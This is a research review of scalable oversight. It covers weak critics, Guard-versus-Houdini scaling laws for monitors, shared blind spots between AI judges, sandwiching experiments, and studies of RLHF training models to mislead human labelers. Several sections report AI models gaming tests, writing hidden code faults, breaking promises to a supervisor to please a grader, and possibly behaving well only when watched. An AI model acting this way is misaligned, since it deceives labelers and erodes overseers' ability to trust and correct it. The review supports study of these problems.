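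A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. These revisions improved the strong model's results on tests of reasoning and alignment, and training it on the revised answers improved them further. The paper argues that a weak model can give useful criticism more easily than correct labels, because the strong model can combine a hint with its own knowledge. A labeler who receives the same hint has to decide what to do with it without the strong model's knowledge.

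The main difficulty is that approving an output is a different task from refuting it. One failed test is enough to refute a program, but approving it requires confidence that no test would fail. Most evidence that checking takes little effort comes from counting how many known flaws a checker finds, which is a poor guide to whether it would find flaws that nobody has found yet.

A checker also has to know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a problem that a 20-line program solves as well as possible. The models' accuracy was 30–49 percentage points below the program's, mainly because they didn't know which check to make. The check itself was trivial, and telling the models what to compare closed most of the gap, raising the average accuracy of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. More capable models weren't clearly better, though a test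 of nine models could have detected only a large difference.

Some outputs may never be easier to check than to produce. A model can write a thirty-year transit plan for a city in minutes, but some of the plan's effects will take thirty years to appear.

### Whether the helper keeps up

If the same model writes the outputs and the critiques, the critiques should improve along with the outputs. Trębacz and colleagues expect this of Codex, and Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' ability to criticise answers improved faster than their ability to write answers that were hard to criticise. But a developer who doesn't trust a new model may not trust its critiques either, and may prefer help from an older, weaker model. The developer then needs to know how much more capable the new model can be before the older one's critiques stop helping.

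Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it and is usually more capable. Each model has a rating for its skill in each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini, then

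P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

This formula, on a different scale, also links a reward model's scores to labelers' choices. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and assumed that a curve with three parts relates the two ratings. The game rating is flat below some level of general ability, where a model can't really play the game. Above that level, it rises in a straight line until a model plays as well as anyone can, and then it is flat again.

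The slope of the middle part determines how much a gap in general ability affects the game. Suppose the Guard and the Houdini are on the same line, with a slope of 0.5, and the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. It is then 200 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If the slope is 1, the Guard wins 9% of the time.

The researchers found that how steeply a player's rating rises with its general ability differs between games and between roles. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The results were worse for oversight in a game where one player, the Houdini, hides a fault in a program and another, the Guard, tries to find it. The Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose at all. More capable models more often managed to write a fault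 that worked, though the faults they hid were no harder to spot.

Developers could also bridge a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With a slope of 1 and no advantage for either role, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two steps 58% (0.76 × 0.76). In this example, intermediate models help only when the task already favours the overseer.

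With the best number of stages, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the measured trends continue without levelling off and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and all the players were language models from 2025 or earlier. No labeler took part, so the percentages are poor forecasts for assisted labeling. Developers could measure the same slopes for labeling by having people with weaker and stronger helpers judge the outputs of weaker and stronger generators.

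### Errors that the helper and generator share

A helper as capable as the generator avoids this gap, but it may have the same blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1% of flaws. If they miss exactly the same flaws, both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation between their errors.

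Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models. If the same values applied here, two models would both miss 6.4% of flaws, while a model and an equally accurate person would both miss 4.7%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure corrects for agreement by chance, which is common between accurate models. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how much probability they assign to each one. A value of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they behave identically.

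They then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The bias also extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from another company may remove less of it than developers expect.

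Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, but if the trend continues, the best available helper will increasingly overlook what the generator overlooks. A somewhat weaker helper that makes different mistakes could then be more useful. Their training experiments partly support this. When a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more.

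### Whether the helper reports what it detects

In 2022, critiques often left out flaws that the critic's own score seemed to reflect. Recent models usually explain the flaws that influence their choices, at least when they have to reason in writing first. This is encouraging, but it mostly concerns whether models can explain what they notice. A model that can explain a flaw may still leave it out because training has rewarded it for something else.

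There are small signs of this. The assistant that Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022, trained with RLHF to be helpful, sometimes went along with people's misunderstandings instead of correcting them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe more recent evidence from Anthropic in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. This shows that a model's written reasoning can omit something the model has represented internally, but not that a helper would hide flaws.

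One response is to rely less on the helper's honesty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time and the checks are independent, a false claim passes three checks at most 0.8% of the time. But these checks apply only to claims a model makes, so they don't help the labeler find a flaw that the helper never mentioned. Debate gives a second model a reason to point out such a flaw, if it notices it.

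AI control researchers go further and design safeguards for models that may be trying to subvert them. Bodkin and colleagues report that developers have begun to apply these safeguards to working agents, though nobody has yet given a complete argument that they make a powerful, misaligned model safe to deploy.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can test whether people can tell good help from bad only if someone knows the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment for this, known as sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who can't do the task reliably alone, try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then mark the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading medical texts.

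Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Four people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

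| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual people using the model scored about ten points or more above both the model alone and their own unaided scores. These figures are out of date because models have become far better at such questions, but the participants' methods are still of interest because they let a person test an answer without already knowing it. Participants asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer. For questions about the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text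 for them. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback may not have mattered much. The researchers also excluded one person from each group for doing too well alone, with scores of 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, respectively. The design requires people who need help, but these exclusions also removed the people whose accuracy the model was most likely to reduce.

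Help also made people too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

Sandwiching stops working once no expert is better than the model, because nobody can mark the results. Researchers can still use questions a computer can check, or flaws they planted themselves. They can also repeat the experiment with less expert people and older models, then assume the result holds for experts and stronger models. That assumption is hard to test, because a novice who catches errors with a model's help is catching errors an expert could have explained, whereas a model that surpasses every expert may make errors of a kind nobody has learned to recognise. Bowman and colleagues never trained a model on their participants' answers, so their experiment couldn't show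 what would happen if the model learned to please the participants.

Later results give less support to the idea that people can tell good help from bad. In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants who saw a model's candidate answers corrected far fewer of its errors than those who worked alone. Jain and colleagues found that when a model was wrong, labelers became less accurate if they used its reasoning and verdicts, but not if they used its evidence.

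People may also get worse at judging a model's help the longer they rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. People who approve an agent's actions all day stop reading them closely, and experienced programmers start to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If these approvals become training data, the next model learns from worse judgements.

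This position paper is about people who use agents and doesn't measure paid labelers. The closest labeling evidence suggests the opposite in the short run, since Jain and colleagues' labelers became more accurate at working without help as they gained practice. But their task still required them to research each sentence, and labelers who only confirm a model's verdicts would get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important decisions, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do some of the work themselves.

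### Training a model against the labels

Labelers may judge a model accurately at first but poorly later, because training favours whatever they approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge two models' outputs before and after training. A small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and a small DeepSeek model wrote programs for difficult problems.

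The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and one to general votes on chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for programming. People in a pilot had mostly checked code by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

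They then showed people outputs from 250 questions per task, without revealing which version of the model had written them. The 35 judges of the story questions had three minutes each time and could consult the story. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run them.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
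|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were correct barely more often. With the task-specific reward, people judged the outputs less accurately than if they had guessed. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the tasks, and its wrong outputs misled people far less.

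The trained models' errors were harder to notice. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other halfway through. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but usually failed the first test a person tried.

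In a later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. They found that the training code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories. The generator therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good. When the reviewers ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

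When they repeated the training with a newer model and gave the whole story to both that model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. They tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that training. They agree that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

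The human judgements in the original experiment still stand, because people did approve more wrong outputs after the model was trained. But the review undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model, because people with little time can't read long documents either. That setup poorly describes how a careful developer trains a model today, but it is closer to what happens when models surpass their labelers and the labelers lack the information to tell right from wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the generator in the experiment also lacked the information. A more capable generator would often know the right answer, and giving that answer would often be the easiest way to convince a labeler.

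*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, study how a model comes to exploit its grader. A model may repeat whatever has scored well, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and aim for that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Either kind of model is hard to tell apart from one that tries to do what its developers intend, because all three behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

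To separate them, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, implying that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

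They did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the late version's behavior again depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

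The same trend appeared in choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions favored the grader more often over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, but their choices among those three changed little. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. A version of another model that had learned to cheat on programming tests was also more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, with the average shift rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

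These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the grader in the documents was automatic, not a labeler. The results still matter for labels because a model that has learned to aim for a grader's approval could exploit a labeler's weakness that it never encountered in training. It could also behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking, which would make audit results look better than they should. Højmark and colleagues note that models can also game tests like theirs. GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

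The best reason to expect labels to stay useful under training is that developers can keep renewing them. They can collect new labels on the latest outputs, give labelers more information and change the helper when it starts to miss problems. To check whether a model is learning to get past its own reviews, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in people's code. They had seen no serious weakening of the reviews by late 2025, but acknowledge that nobody has a clean way to measure it.

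### How much people will add

Shi and colleagues write that the person at the end of the chain is "fast becoming the weak link", yet they consider combining people and models a feasible goal. They point out that a model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's. Mitchell and colleagues also expect people to remain necessary, because testing can't cover everything an agent might do. They blame poor oversight largely on developers not designing systems for it.

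Other research programmes make little use of people's judgements of individual outputs. Models do all the checking in the staged oversight that Engels and colleagues modelled and in training with weak critics. The results on dividing work between people and models give some reason to expect this, since even good routers gained little from sending work to people on most tasks.

Independent errors may not be enough to keep people useful. Suppose one model misses 10% of flaws. Adding a second model that also misses 10%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.60 with the first model's, leaves 6.4% of flaws that neither catches. Adding a person who misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.41, leaves 8.6%. The person's errors are more independent, but the person misses too many flaws to be the better addition. As models improve and people don't, this comparison will increasingly favour the second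 model.

The calculation treats all flaws alike, but training affects them differently. If every available model misses a certain kind of flaw, the generator isn't penalised for it, so the flaw can become common even if it was rare at first. A person who catches even one in ten of these flaws gives developers examples that no number of similar models could provide, and a few may be enough to add a rule or retrain the critic. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether such flaws exist and whether people can recognise them.

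Neither side has much direct evidence. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how people could keep up with the amount of code and experiments that AI agents produce. Developers could track whether oversight holds with Shi and colleagues' measure of opportunity, the share of items that people get right and a model gets wrong. They could measure it on the same items with each new model, and look separately at the items that all their models get wrong.
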